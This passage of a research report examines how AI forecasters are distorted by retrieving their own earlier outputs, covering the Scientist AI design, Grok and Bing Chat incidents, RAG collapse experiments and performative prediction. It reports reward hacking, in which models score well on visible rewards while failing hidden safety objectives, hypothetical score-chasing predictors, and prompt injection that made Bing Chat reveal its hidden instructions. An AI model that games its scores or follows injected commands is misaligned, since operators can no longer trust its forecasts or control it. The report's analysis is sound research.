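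The Scientist AI design also allows a deliberate memory. When the guardrail checks an answer, the context may include past deployment queries, which could help it track small risks that add up. Bengio and colleagues also mention a running risk budget, which would require something outside the Predictor to keep the total.

An operator could supply that history for safety checks and withhold it when the Predictor makes forecasts. This would restrict access to the private record, but a search could still find the public one.

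### Chatbots that found reports about themselves

Commercial chatbots have already retrieved text about their own behaviour. In July 2025, xAI deleted posts in which its chatbot Grok had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), the posts appeared a day before xAI planned to release Grok 4.

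On 15 July, xAI explained why Grok 4 had been giving strange answers to users who asked for its surname. According to the company's statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the MechaHitler posts. The Decoder (2025) also reported this explanation, which rests on xAI's own account.

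The timing suggests that an earlier version of Grok wrote the original posts. If so, one model's output affected its successor's answers, and this didn't require training the successor on the posts. A frozen predictor's old forecasts could therefore still affect the answers of the version that replaces it.

xAI described a second problem in the same statement. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. Willison had already noticed that Grok looked for opinions expressed by itself or its owner, a habit that could narrow its answers if it kept citing its own past views.

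xAI responded by changing the instructions that Grok receives with every conversation. One new line, which Willison found in the published changes, tells the model to base its responses on independent analysis. This was a sensible repair, but it also illustrates how the results of deployed answers can alter a system without altering any weights.

Microsoft's Bing Chat had a similar problem in February 2023. Ars Technica had reported that users could make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions through prompt injection, putting commands in the text a model reads. A follow-up article, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, described how Bing Chat could find news coverage about itself and dispute it. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) dates the follow-up to 14 February.

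A reporter for Tom's Hardware independently asked Bing Chat about an Ars Technica article on the chatbot's vulnerability to prompt injection, and it called the article "a hoax that has been created by someone who wants to harm me".

Grok treated a joke about itself as information, and Bing Chat rejected a news report about itself as an attack. A forecaster could make either mistake when it reads about its own record. But neither chatbot was improving its score over repeated attempts, so these cases are evidence that context feedback occurs in ordinary products, not that it leads models to steer events.

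### Whether a predictor trained only for accuracy would do the same

In all the experiments, people gave the models a goal. Song and colleagues asked for the best answer given past scores, Pan and colleagues for engagement, and Chen and colleagues for programs that pass tests. Grok and Bing Chat were commercial assistants, which companies generally train to give answers that people like.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models, even without training on the task, achieved high visible rewards while doing worse on hidden safety objectives. It attributed this to capable models optimising an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A predictor trained only to estimate probabilities has no visible reward to optimise when it answers. A record of its past forecasts and their errors could serve as one, but only under certain conditions.

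The record must reach the predictor's context, and the forecasts in it must have influenced the outcomes. Both are plausible for a forecaster with many readers and a search tool. The predictor must also use the record to choose an answer that will score well, although it should use the record only as evidence about the world. It is much less certain that training on archives would produce such a predictor.

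Suppose a search returns 20 of a predictor's old forecasts about small companies. In ten cases, it forecast a 25% fall in the share price, investors sold, and the price fell by 24%. In the other ten, it forecast no change, and the price rose or fell by 10%. The squared error is 1 for each forecast of a fall and 100 for each forecast of no change.

Now suppose someone asks about another company, which is in good health, and keeps the answer secret until the outcome is known. A predictor that treats the record as evidence should conclude that published forecasts move these shares and that a secret one won't, so it should forecast no change. A model that repeats whatever scored well would forecast a 25% fall. If the answer were public, a forecast of a 25% fall might come true whichever model made it, so we couldn't tell the two apart by their accuracy on public forecasts.

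There is reason to expect the Scientist AI Predictor to pass this test, because its training is consequence-invariant and a published score would enter its context only as a communication-act record. Bengio and colleagues expect the same treatment to give some protection against prompt injection, because the Predictor would treat a command in a document as something a person wrote rather than as an instruction to follow.

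A model that learns to predict analysts who repeated whatever kind of forecast had won them attention might still do the same when given a record of its own forecasts. The communication-act records are meant to prevent this too, so whether it happens depends on how well they work in practice.

Training a predictor to ignore its record altogether would also prevent useful corrections. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, the small Qwen model's forecasts were much too high after it read the news, and it could have learned to lower them if it had seen the results. This is also in-context learning from outcomes, and it is useful as long as the forecasts did not affect the events.

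No published experiment appears to have tested whether a predictor trained only for accuracy will chase scores in its context. Bengio and colleagues leave most empirical work on their design for the future, but they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and sorted data. To test for score-chasing, researchers could then give the model records like the one about small companies and compare its secret and public forecasts.

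If a model failed to exploit the record, that result would need careful interpretation, since *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* warns that apparently safe behaviour can come from misunderstanding the task. Many forecasting systems that use search currently run on general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.5. The experiments on reward hacking apply more directly to these systems than to a predictor that nobody has built yet.

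## Retrieved documents that repeat the predictor's own answers

A predictor's own record can mislead it even if it isn't trying to raise its score. If a search returns an article that repeats one of its old forecasts, and the predictor treats the article as independent evidence, it will become more confident without having learned anything. Such an article is a self-derived document, meaning one whose content comes wholly or partly from the predictor's earlier output, whoever wrote it.

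### How an answer gets back into the search results

Suppose that a predictor publishes a probability of 0.6 that a regulator will approve a merger. A later search can return this forecast in four main forms:

- A verbatim copy, such as a newspaper report that the predictor gives the merger a 60% chance.
- An article built on the answer. Someone asks a language model to expand the forecast into a thousand words on why the merger will probably go through. The text is new, but the judgement isn't.
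- Human writing whose substance came from the predictor. An analyst consults it in the morning and writes in the afternoon, in her own words and without mentioning it, that approval looks likely.
- Text by another model. A second forecaster gives 0.62 because its own search found the articles above, or because its developers trained it on them.

The origin is easiest to recognise in a copy because it usually includes the predictor's name. The analyst's paragraph contains neither the name nor any machine-written text that a detector could find. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) gives a similar example of a writer who gets a list of the best films from ChatGPT and then writes the article themselves.

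Few of these documents only repeat the predictor's answer. The newspaper may have interviewed an official, and the second forecaster may have read a court filing that the first one missed. If the official's responses in the interview are twice as likely when approval is coming as when it is not, the forecast should rise from 0.6 to 0.75. Discarding every self-derived document would waste this evidence. Reports of events that the forecast caused raise a separate problem, because those events did happen.

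Nobody knows how much of what search tools return derives from the predictor's own answers, but a good deal of it is machine-written. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about 1,000 questions and ran them through GPTZero, a commercial detector. It classified 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The June figure was 45.8% for questions that compare products, places or people, and 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve one's personal brand. Companies have a commercial reason to publish pages that answer such questions, so the share may differ for questions about elections or court cases. The detector can't determine whether a page began as a model's answer to the same question.

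### One forecast counted six times

In the merger example, 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the search returns five articles that repeat the forecast, and the predictor treats each as an independent report that is twice as likely to appear if the regulator will approve the merger as if it won't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 2 five times:

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48

Odds of 48 to 1 are a probability of 0.98, but the correct answer is still 0.6. The articles appeared because the predictor had published 0.6, and they would have appeared whether or not approval was coming, so each should multiply the odds by 1.

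If mergers like this one succeed 60% of the time, the five worthless articles raise the predictor's expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

The error can grow if people go on to publish the new forecast as well. In a simple model, the predictor's own evidence supplies a fixed log-odds L₀ (the logarithm of the odds), and the predictor adds *k* times the log-odds of its last published forecast, where *k* is the total weight it gives to the repetitions:

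next log-odds = L₀ + k × last log-odds

If *k* is between 0 and 1, the forecasts settle at a log-odds of L₀ / (1 − k). A forecast that starts at a probability of 0.6 settles at 0.69 when *k* is 0.5 and at 0.98 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the forecasts keep moving towards certainty. With five articles in the context, a weight of 0.2 for each is enough to cause this.

Repetition therefore exaggerates the first answer, so a forecast of 0.4 would drift towards 0 and one of 0.6 towards 1. This is worrying when the first answer was partly luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model might give 0.45 on one attempt and 0.55 on another. Whichever answer people published first could then determine the direction in which later forecasts drift.

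Frozen weights don't prevent this, but they make it reversible. L₀ never changes, so if somebody removed the five articles from the collection, the forecast would immediately return to 0.6. But when developers retrain a model on its own output, the distortion becomes part of the weights.

### Grouping documents by origin

Some forecasting programs try to sort documents by origin before counting them. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read each retrieved document separately and estimate how strongly it supports each possible outcome. A fixed formula then combines these estimates with a starting probability. The formula assumes that the documents are independent once the outcome is known, which is false when several pages quote the same report. The language model therefore also labels each document's source family, and the program keeps only one document per family.

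This would reduce the five merger articles to one and lower the forecast from 0.98 to 0.75. That forecast is still too high because the remaining article repeats the starting probability. LEAP guards against the reverse mistake by hiding the evidence from the model when it sets the starting probability, since the formula would otherwise count that evidence twice. A self-derived article causes the same double counting by putting the starting probability into the evidence. To remove the double counting completely, the program would have to identify the family as the predictor's own and give it no weight.

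The labels also depend on what each page reveals. A model that sees one document at a time can't notice that two unattributed articles contain the same unusual figure. Given the same evidence, LEAP did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a model that read everything at once, but that comparison tested the whole method, and grouping is only one part of it.

The Scientist AI design proposed by Bengio and colleagues relies on inference rather than labels. It would record each article as a communication act, with its source, venue and time, and the Predictor would have to explain why the source made the statement.

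A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved facts that might explain a record. Whenever a record asserts something, the Explainer must propose that the assertion is true, but it can also propose other explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect facts that each explain many records to be favoured, because they give a simpler account of the data.

Suppose the five merger articles are dated 2 to 6 March, and the collection also includes the forecast that the predictor published on 1 March. That forecast could explain all five articles. If the predictor accepts this explanation, it stops counting the articles as evidence about the merger, and its answer stays at 0.6.

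This can work even if no article names its source. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 10% chance that the five articles have a common origin, and all five give a figure of 60%. Articles with a common origin would always agree, whereas each independent analyst would match the first article's figure one time in five. The chance of four independent matches is 1 in 625, so the odds of a common origin go from 9 to 1 against to about 69 to 1 in favour. The forecast should therefore barely move from 0.6.

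The inference is much weaker when the articles paraphrase without attribution. If they state only that approval is likely, and half of all independent analysts would write the same, the chance of four independent matches is 1 in 16. The probability of a common origin is then only 64%. The Predictor has to average 0.6, the right forecast if the origin is shared, and 0.98, the right forecast if it isn't, weighted by probability, which gives 0.74. An ideal reasoner with the same information could do no better, yet the forecast has risen by 14 points because of articles that repeat the Predictor's own answer.

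The starting figure of 10% may be too low. A frozen predictor learns how often writers copy one another from text written before its release, when nobody could have copied it. If it becomes popular, a growing share of what people write will come from its answers, but its weights won't reflect the change.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting process will sometimes make errors, which they would handle by giving less certain answers or none. Unattributed reuse is harder to handle because the record contains no error. The analyst did write that approval looked likely, on the date and in the newspaper recorded, but the record omits where she got the idea.

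### When the echo is a market price

A prediction market is harder to interpret than an article. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price is roughly the probability they collectively assign to the event. Forecasters have good reason to check the price because it can replace part of a search. But traders also read forecasts, and the price doesn't show which sources they used.

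Suppose half of all such mergers go through, but the predictor's own evidence raises its estimate for this one to 0.70, which it publishes. It later finds the contract trading at 0.60. How it should respond depends on how traders arrived at that price.

| How the price reached 0.60 | What it adds to the predictor's evidence | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Traders knew nothing themselves and partly followed the forecast | Nothing | 0.70 |
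| Traders ignored the forecast and had their own evidence for approval | Multiplies the odds by 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Traders accepted the forecast in full and had their own evidence against approval | Multiplies the odds by 0.64 | 0.60 |

The same price can therefore be a reason to keep, raise or lower the forecast. A real price will usually reflect a mix of traders who follow the forecast, traders who ignore it and traders who know something it missed.

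Dates help a little. If the price jumped within minutes of the forecast and no other news appeared, the jump was probably an echo of the forecast. After a few days, the forecast's effect is much harder to separate from other causes, since one trader follows the forecast, another follows the first trader, and real news arrives in the meantime. A communication-act record wouldn't solve this. The contract did trade at 0.60, so the Scientist AI might store the price as a direct measurement, but that measurement leaves out why people traded.

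*Forecast-Dojo* avoids the problem by keeping market prices out of its forecasters' instructions and comparing their forecasts with the market afterwards. This gives a clean comparison, but an operator who did the same in practice would lose whatever the traders knew.

### Models that read their own articles

*RAG Collapse* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), an August 2026 preprint by Druck and Smith, reports the most direct experiment on documents derived from a model's own answers. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite Growth, used 1,019 questions and made over a million calls to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of the questions would interest marketers, such as which restaurants in a city are best.

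Each simulation began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in response to the question. In every round, the model read a set of pages and answered the question ten times. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer. The three simulations differed in how these articles got back to the model:

- In Replace All, new articles replaced every page after each round, for 10 rounds.
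- In Replace One, a new article replaced one page per round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, a new article joined a growing pool that still contained the original pages. A search program picked the ten most relevant passages from the pool for the model to read, for 30 rounds.

Druck and Smith counted the answers in a round as collapsed when all ten were essentially the same. For questions that compare things, this meant that every answer named the same set. For more general questions, it meant that GPT-5.2 judged every pair it checked to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives a selection.

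| Simulation | Model | Type of question | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | Comparison | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Comparison | 60 | 2% | 92% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison | 101 | 2% | 77% |
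| Search | GPT-5.2 | Comparison | 742 | 7% | 74% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | General | 102 | 8% | 83% |

One question was who the best streamers are on Twitch, a live video website. At first, five of GPT-5.2's ten answers included the streamer xQc. After five rounds of Replace One, all ten did, and none included Ninja, whom the model had often named at the start. When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, different streamers remained each time. Chance differences in the early answers had become fixed, as expected from the log-odds model. Even names that appeared in all ten initial answers were gone by the end in 7% to 10% of cases.

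A single self-authored article was often enough to cause collapse. In Replace One, 23% of the comparison questions had already collapsed when one of the five to ten pages was self-authored, compared with 29% when all of them were. Druck and Smith also ran a control without self-authored articles and found no collapse, but they report this in one sentence and give no figures.

To find out why one article had so much influence, the researchers looked at which pages the model cited. It cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that GPTZero classed as AI-written and 7.4% of those it classed as human. (The share of AI-written pages in January was also 38.9%, by coincidence.) The model evidently had no strong preference for machine-written text in general.

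The model cited self-authored articles more often than other pages with similar quality scores. Each self-authored article was written to answer the exact question being asked, and when GPT-5.2 scored every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, these articles scored higher on most of them, especially on giving a direct answer. But among 193 pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38% of the self-authored ones and 13% of the others. In a regression that held all eight scores constant, self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 29). AI authorship by itself had no effect.

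Druck and Smith couldn't tell whether the model favored the articles for their style or for conclusions it would have reached anyway. The second explanation would be more troubling for a predictor, because rewording an article would disguise its style, but an article that borrowed the predictor's conclusion would still sway it unusually strongly.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to forecasts. Druck and Smith deliberately left out questions with one correct answer, so ten identical lists of streamers aren't necessarily wrong, whereas a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. If a forecaster predicted approval in five of ten attempts, but in all ten after reading its own articles, it would be overconfident. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't measure it.

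The simulations are also harsher than ordinary use in some respects. Nobody else published anything while they ran, so no fresh reporting competed with the model's articles. The model's instructions were to answer from the pages, which had titles and numbers but no web addresses, so it was harder to work out where they came from. *RAG Collapse* therefore mainly tests unattributed reuse, and it leaves open whether a predictor given the source and date of every page would do better.

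### Whether the search finds the copies

A self-derived document does no harm unless the search returns it. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how often that would happen. Five models of the time, including GPT-3.5, used retrieved documents to answer 800 factual questions from four public datasets. After each of ten rounds, a program removed any phrases that would reveal a model had written the answers, then added the answers to the documents being searched.

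After the first addition of generated text, that text made up 81% to 86% of the top five results from BGE, a neural search program, depending on the collection. It made up 20% to 58% of those from BM25, an older method that matches words. By the tenth round, human writing made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This decline is partly arithmetic, because each round added generated text and no human text.

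The models answered about as many questions correctly at the end as at the start, but hardly any question changed from wrong to right between rounds. In the last round, the top results nearly always contained the right answer for questions the models got right, and almost never did for questions they got wrong. Each wrong answer had helped lower the ranking of the documents that could have corrected it. A frozen predictor depends on those documents even more, since nothing else can correct what its weights got wrong.

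Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, repeated the exercise with newer models and real web pages. They collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 more pages per question by combining the originals, and told it to write like an expert in getting pages to rank highly in search engines. They added these pages one at a time and measured which pages reached the top ten results.

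| Synthetic pages in the pool | In top ten, BM25 | In top ten, ranked by a language model | Answers correct, BM25 | Answers correct, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Accuracy held up, probably because about 67% of the synthetic pages were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. But most of the evidence now consisted of rewrites of the same ten pages. A predictor that counted every rewrite as a separate source would make the same error as in the merger example and grow more confident while its accuracy stayed the same. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not detect this loss of calibration.

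In a second scenario, the generator replaced facts with believable errors. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of these pages out of the top ten, but BM25 gave them 19% of the places once they made up 67% of the pool, and its accuracy fell to 65.6%. The language-model ranker was therefore good at filtering out pages with errors, but it did not filter out competently written pages that repeated the same material.

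Sunhao Dai and colleagues found that neural search programs rank generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers call this tendency "source bias", a term that *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) credits to Dai's group. One hypothesis is that these programs give higher relevance scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. This would favor generated text, which tends to be predictable.

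*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to the training data. Developers train a search program on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. If the relevant ones tend to share some superficial feature, the program learns to favor that feature, which generated text often has. If this is right, the bias isn't inherent to neural networks, and better training examples might reduce it.

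*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching search methods have shown varying preferences, unlike neural ones. The experiments above fit this description. BM25 was fairly resistant to generated texts when they were plain answers, but it gave synthetic pages 81% of the top places when their writer had deliberately included distinctive keywords. An operator therefore can't count on word matching to keep the copies out.

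These studies mostly concern generated text in general, but *RAG Collapse* found that models especially trust text they wrote themselves. The two effects can compound. In the Search simulation, the search program returned the model's own passages more often than their share of the pool would predict, and the model then cited them more often than their share of what it read would predict.

### Several models reading one another

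Text by other models can repeat evidence the predictor has already counted, even if the predictor never reads its own words. Suppose two forecasters have read the same documents about the merger and both arrive at 0.6 from a base rate of 0.5. If each then treats the other's forecast as independent evidence, both move to 0.69. A second exchange moves them to 0.84, although neither has learned anything new about the regulator.

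In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) let three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral share a pool of posts about cryptocurrencies. The pool began with 20 posts, with nearly equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. By the end, the models had written about 90% of the posts.

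In the first round, the three models gave different answers. Meta's model predicted that the price would stay around $30,000 until an announcement on interest rates, while DeepSeek's mentioned companies such as PayPal adopting cryptocurrencies. After 60 rounds, all three predicted continued mainstream adoption along with market volatility and security concerns, in almost the same words. The distance between their average answers, measured using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), had fallen from about 20 to about 5.

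The final sentences were no bolder than the first ones, and they no longer included the specific price. Convergence on a shared view therefore doesn't always mean greater confidence. Wang and colleagues call the outcome neither good nor bad in itself. Their experiment covers a single question, and the models read random posts instead of search results. They also prove that a simplified system converges, but it uses statistical distributions called Gaussian mixtures instead of language models.

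By the last round, the three models agreed about Bitcoin mostly because of the shared pool, but a reader would naturally treat their agreement as some confirmation, and so would a fourth model. The Scientist AI design doesn't yet fully address this situation, because Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave the interaction of several to future work.

### The missing test on forecasts

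No published experiment appears to have measured how retrieving a forecaster's own earlier answers affects the accuracy or calibration of its probability forecasts. The studies above measured the variety of answers, the ranking of documents or the accuracy of factual answers.

The gap exists partly because researchers often test forecasters by replaying past events with an archive of old news, which avoids waiting for outcomes. The archive was complete before the model made its first forecast, so it can't contain articles about the model's forecasts. A system could do well in these tests and still have a problem that appears only after people start to quote it.

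*Forecast-Dojo* comes closest to testing how a predictor's own earlier answers affect its forecasts. It asks models about the same event on several successive dates, and a model either starts afresh each time or receives the notebook it wrote on the previous date, which contains its assessment, the evidence for it and the questions still open. The notebook reduced the cost of research by a median of 24%, but forecasts improved for only 6 of the 12 models.

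The notebook's mixed results across models suggest that rereading an old forecast doesn't always cause serious double counting, since otherwise the notebook would probably have hurt nearly every model. But this evidence applies only to labelled copies. The model was told that the notebook was its own earlier assessment and was given the evidence behind it, so it could avoid counting anything twice. It would not have that information if it retrieved five newspaper articles that repeated a forecast without mentioning where it came from.

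Researchers could combine the two designs by taking questions with known outcomes, adding articles based on the model's first forecasts to the archive, and asking the model again. Only half of the articles could name the model as their source. Comparing the model's calibration with labeled and unlabeled articles would show how much the labels help, and comparing the labeled results with those from the original archive would show how much damage remains.

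## Predictions that change the events later retrieved

A predictor's forecasts can distort its later ones even if its search returns nothing that repeats them. Suppose it publishes a forecast that a bank may fail, worried depositors withdraw their money, and a reporter who has never heard of the forecast describes the queue outside. The article is true, independently written, and informative, because a bank that has lost deposits is more likely to fail. Ignoring the article would make the predictor wrong about the bank, but taking it at face value may lead it to publish a higher forecast and cause more withdrawals.

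### Performative prediction and stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses such loops mathematically. It calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. Its first example is a lender who thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They describe a model by its parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that its own use produces:

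θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again, because its predictions already fit what happens after people act on them.

However, a stable model doesn't necessarily get the best score. One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2q when the forecast is q. The stable forecast is 0.75, because heads then comes up 75% of the time, and its expected squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, since heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183, because it makes the coin more predictable.

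Developers often mistake performative effects for ordinary changes in the world, and respond by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues ask what happens if they do this repeatedly, each time fitting the model to the data that the previous version produced. They prove that the models converge to a single stable one if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere, so a high value means the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that product is below 1, which requires that people not react too strongly to a change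 in the forecast.

If the condition does not hold, there may be no stable model. In one of the paper's examples, translated into banking, a government rescues a bank whenever the published chance of failure is at least 50%. Without a rescue, the bank is certain to fail. A forecast of 100% brings a rescue and the bank survives, so retraining produces a forecast of 0%. The government then does nothing, the bank fails, and the next forecast is 100% again.

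### A bank that becomes riskier every month

Freezing the predictor's weights prevents retraining, but it doesn't necessarily end the loop if the predictor uses retrieval. The comparison below is not from Perdomo and colleagues, who don't discuss retrieval. It needs only simple arithmetic.

Suppose the chance that a bank will fail within a year is

risk = 0.05 + 0.9q

when the published forecast is q, and 0.05 when nobody publishes one. Each month, a frozen predictor searches the news and finds an accurate report of last month's risk, based perhaps on the price of insuring the bank's debts. It publishes that figure as the current risk and ignores the effect of doing so.

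| Month | Published forecast | Risk after publication | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.172 | 0.036 |
| 12 | 0.359 | 0.373 | 0.014 |
| 24 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.004 |

The forecasts approach 0.5, the only value that remains correct once published, without any change to the weights. They come within one percentage point of 0.5 in month 38.

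Now suppose that the developers use no retrieval, but retrain the predictor every month on what happened at many identical banks that received the same forecast. With squared error as the loss, the best new forecast is the average outcome under the old one. Both systems therefore follow the same rule:

next forecast = 0.05 + 0.9 × last forecast

Retrieval carries last month's risk into the next forecast through the context, just as retraining does through the weights, and the convergence condition is the same. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on the sensitivity is 1. The sensitivity here is 0.9, so the forecasts converge.

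An operator who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem, because the forecast is never more than 4.5 points too low and the shortfall shrinks as the bank gets into more trouble. The operator might conclude that the predictor is slightly out of date and have it search every day. This would speed up the loop. If depositors reacted as quickly, the bank would reach a risk of nearly 50% in less than six weeks.

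A sensitivity of 0.9 is extreme. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the forecasts would settle at 0.10, and with 0.1, at 0.056, hardly above the risk without a forecast. The loop is therefore mainly a danger for widely trusted predictors and for events that depend on confidence, such as bank runs. But the example also makes recovery unrealistically easy, because the bank's risk depends only on the latest forecast. Publishing 0.05 again would immediately bring the risk back to 0.095, whereas real depositors might not return.

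The predictor in this example isn't steering. If it chose its forecasts to get the best score, it wouldn't settle at 0.5. The expected squared error of a published forecast q is

0.05 + 0.8q − 0.8q²

The expected squared error peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5 and falls to 0.05 at both q = 0 and q = 1. A score-maximising predictor could therefore announce either that the bank is safe or that it will fail, and the second announcement would make failure 95% likely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best-scoring models must be close together when the sensitivity is low, but for squared error on probabilities their bound is twice the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the bound allows a gap of 1.8, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

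Retrieval can thus cause the same drift as repeated retraining, even though it gives the predictor no incentive to score well. Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this drift, because it guards against a preference for certain outcomes and this predictor has none. The safety guarantee of Bengio and colleagues also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

### Forecasts that remain correct once published

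The Scientist AI design avoids the drift by having the Predictor account for the effect of publication. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, so the Predictor can estimate the bank's risk separately for each forecast that the system might publish. Bengio and colleagues then state a consistency constraint for the published value:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

The Predictor must still give the probability q after taking into account that people will read q. In the bank example, only 0.5 satisfies this constraint.

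To apply it, the Predictor needs an estimate of how strongly people react, which retrieval can help provide. In the first two months, the forecast rose from 0.05 to 0.095 and the resulting risk rose from 0.095 to 0.1355. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.9. A predictor that retrieved both its old forecasts and the later risks could therefore estimate its own influence without any training. Real data would be much noisier, because other news also affects the bank.

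A predictor that accounts for its own influence is accurate, but it doesn't protect the bank. It solves the equation and publishes a forecast of 50% in the first month, which raises the risk to 50% at once, whereas a predictor that ignores its influence takes about three years to bring the risk close to that level.

The guardrail has to provide the protection. Publishing 0.5 raises the log-odds of the bank's failure by 2.9 compared with publishing nothing, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast if the designers have listed the failure as a harmful event. But the guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate that increase. If the Predictor doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts, it will estimate the increase as zero and the guardrail will release them all.

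Withholding a prediction may also do harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, but acknowledge that some situations need a separate analysis. If a well-known forecaster publishes figures for every bank except one, depositors may infer that the missing bank is in trouble.

Some questions have several consistent answers. Heitzig imagines a startup founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money they put in. If the oracle announces a chance of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that becomes the actual chance of success. With no answer, the chance would be 0.4.

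Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, the code around the Predictor. For each forecast the system might publish, only one prediction of what would follow is correct, so the Predictor has no choice to make. The Scaffold then picks among the consistent forecasts by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of a harmful event. If no forecast is consistent, it can publish the one that comes closest. For the bank that the government may rescue, the closest forecast is 0.5, but the rescue then makes the true risk 0, an error of 50 percentage points.

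Retrieval can settle the choice before any audited rule applies. Suppose a frozen predictor starts with the founder's 0.4 and each month publishes the latest chance of success that it finds in the news. Using the formula in Heitzig's example, the forecast falls to 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17 on its way to 0.1. If the first report had put her chances at 0.85, the forecast would have risen towards 0.9 instead. Her prospects would therefore depend on whether the first report was above or below 0.8, although nobody had decided that this should matter. An operator who wants the Scaffold to make this choice must ensure that the Predictor doesn't simply repeat the latest figure.

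### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig objects to the oracle choosing any single number, because each of the three values would influence the founder's company and her question gives no basis for choosing among them. Written criteria make the choice visible, but somebody still has to decide what the criteria should favour.

He proposes reporting a set of probabilities that meets two conditions. First, whichever part of the set readers adopt and act on, the resulting probability must also be in the set. Second, every probability in the set must be one that would result if readers acted on some part of the set or ignored the answer. Several sets may meet both conditions, so the oracle reports the smallest, which he proves always exists and isn't empty. If publication has no effect, this set contains only the ordinary forecast.

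The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Assume that the probability of the outcome responds smoothly to single forecasts and never falls when the forecast rises, and that announcing an interval never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause. The answer is then the interval between the probability with no forecast and the value that repeated forecasting would eventually reach, which for the bank is 0.05 to 0.5.

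To find the upper end, the oracle starts at 0.05 and repeatedly calculates what would happen if it published the last result, which gives 0.095, 0.136 and so on. These are the frozen predictor's monthly forecasts, but the oracle calculates them before publishing anything, so no depositor has to react to them.

This approach removes the oracle's discretion but not its effect on the bank. If depositors acted on the middle of the range, 0.275, the risk would rise to about 0.30, six times the risk if the oracle made no prediction. Heitzig accepts this influence, but an operator who wants to protect the bank would still need a guardrail.

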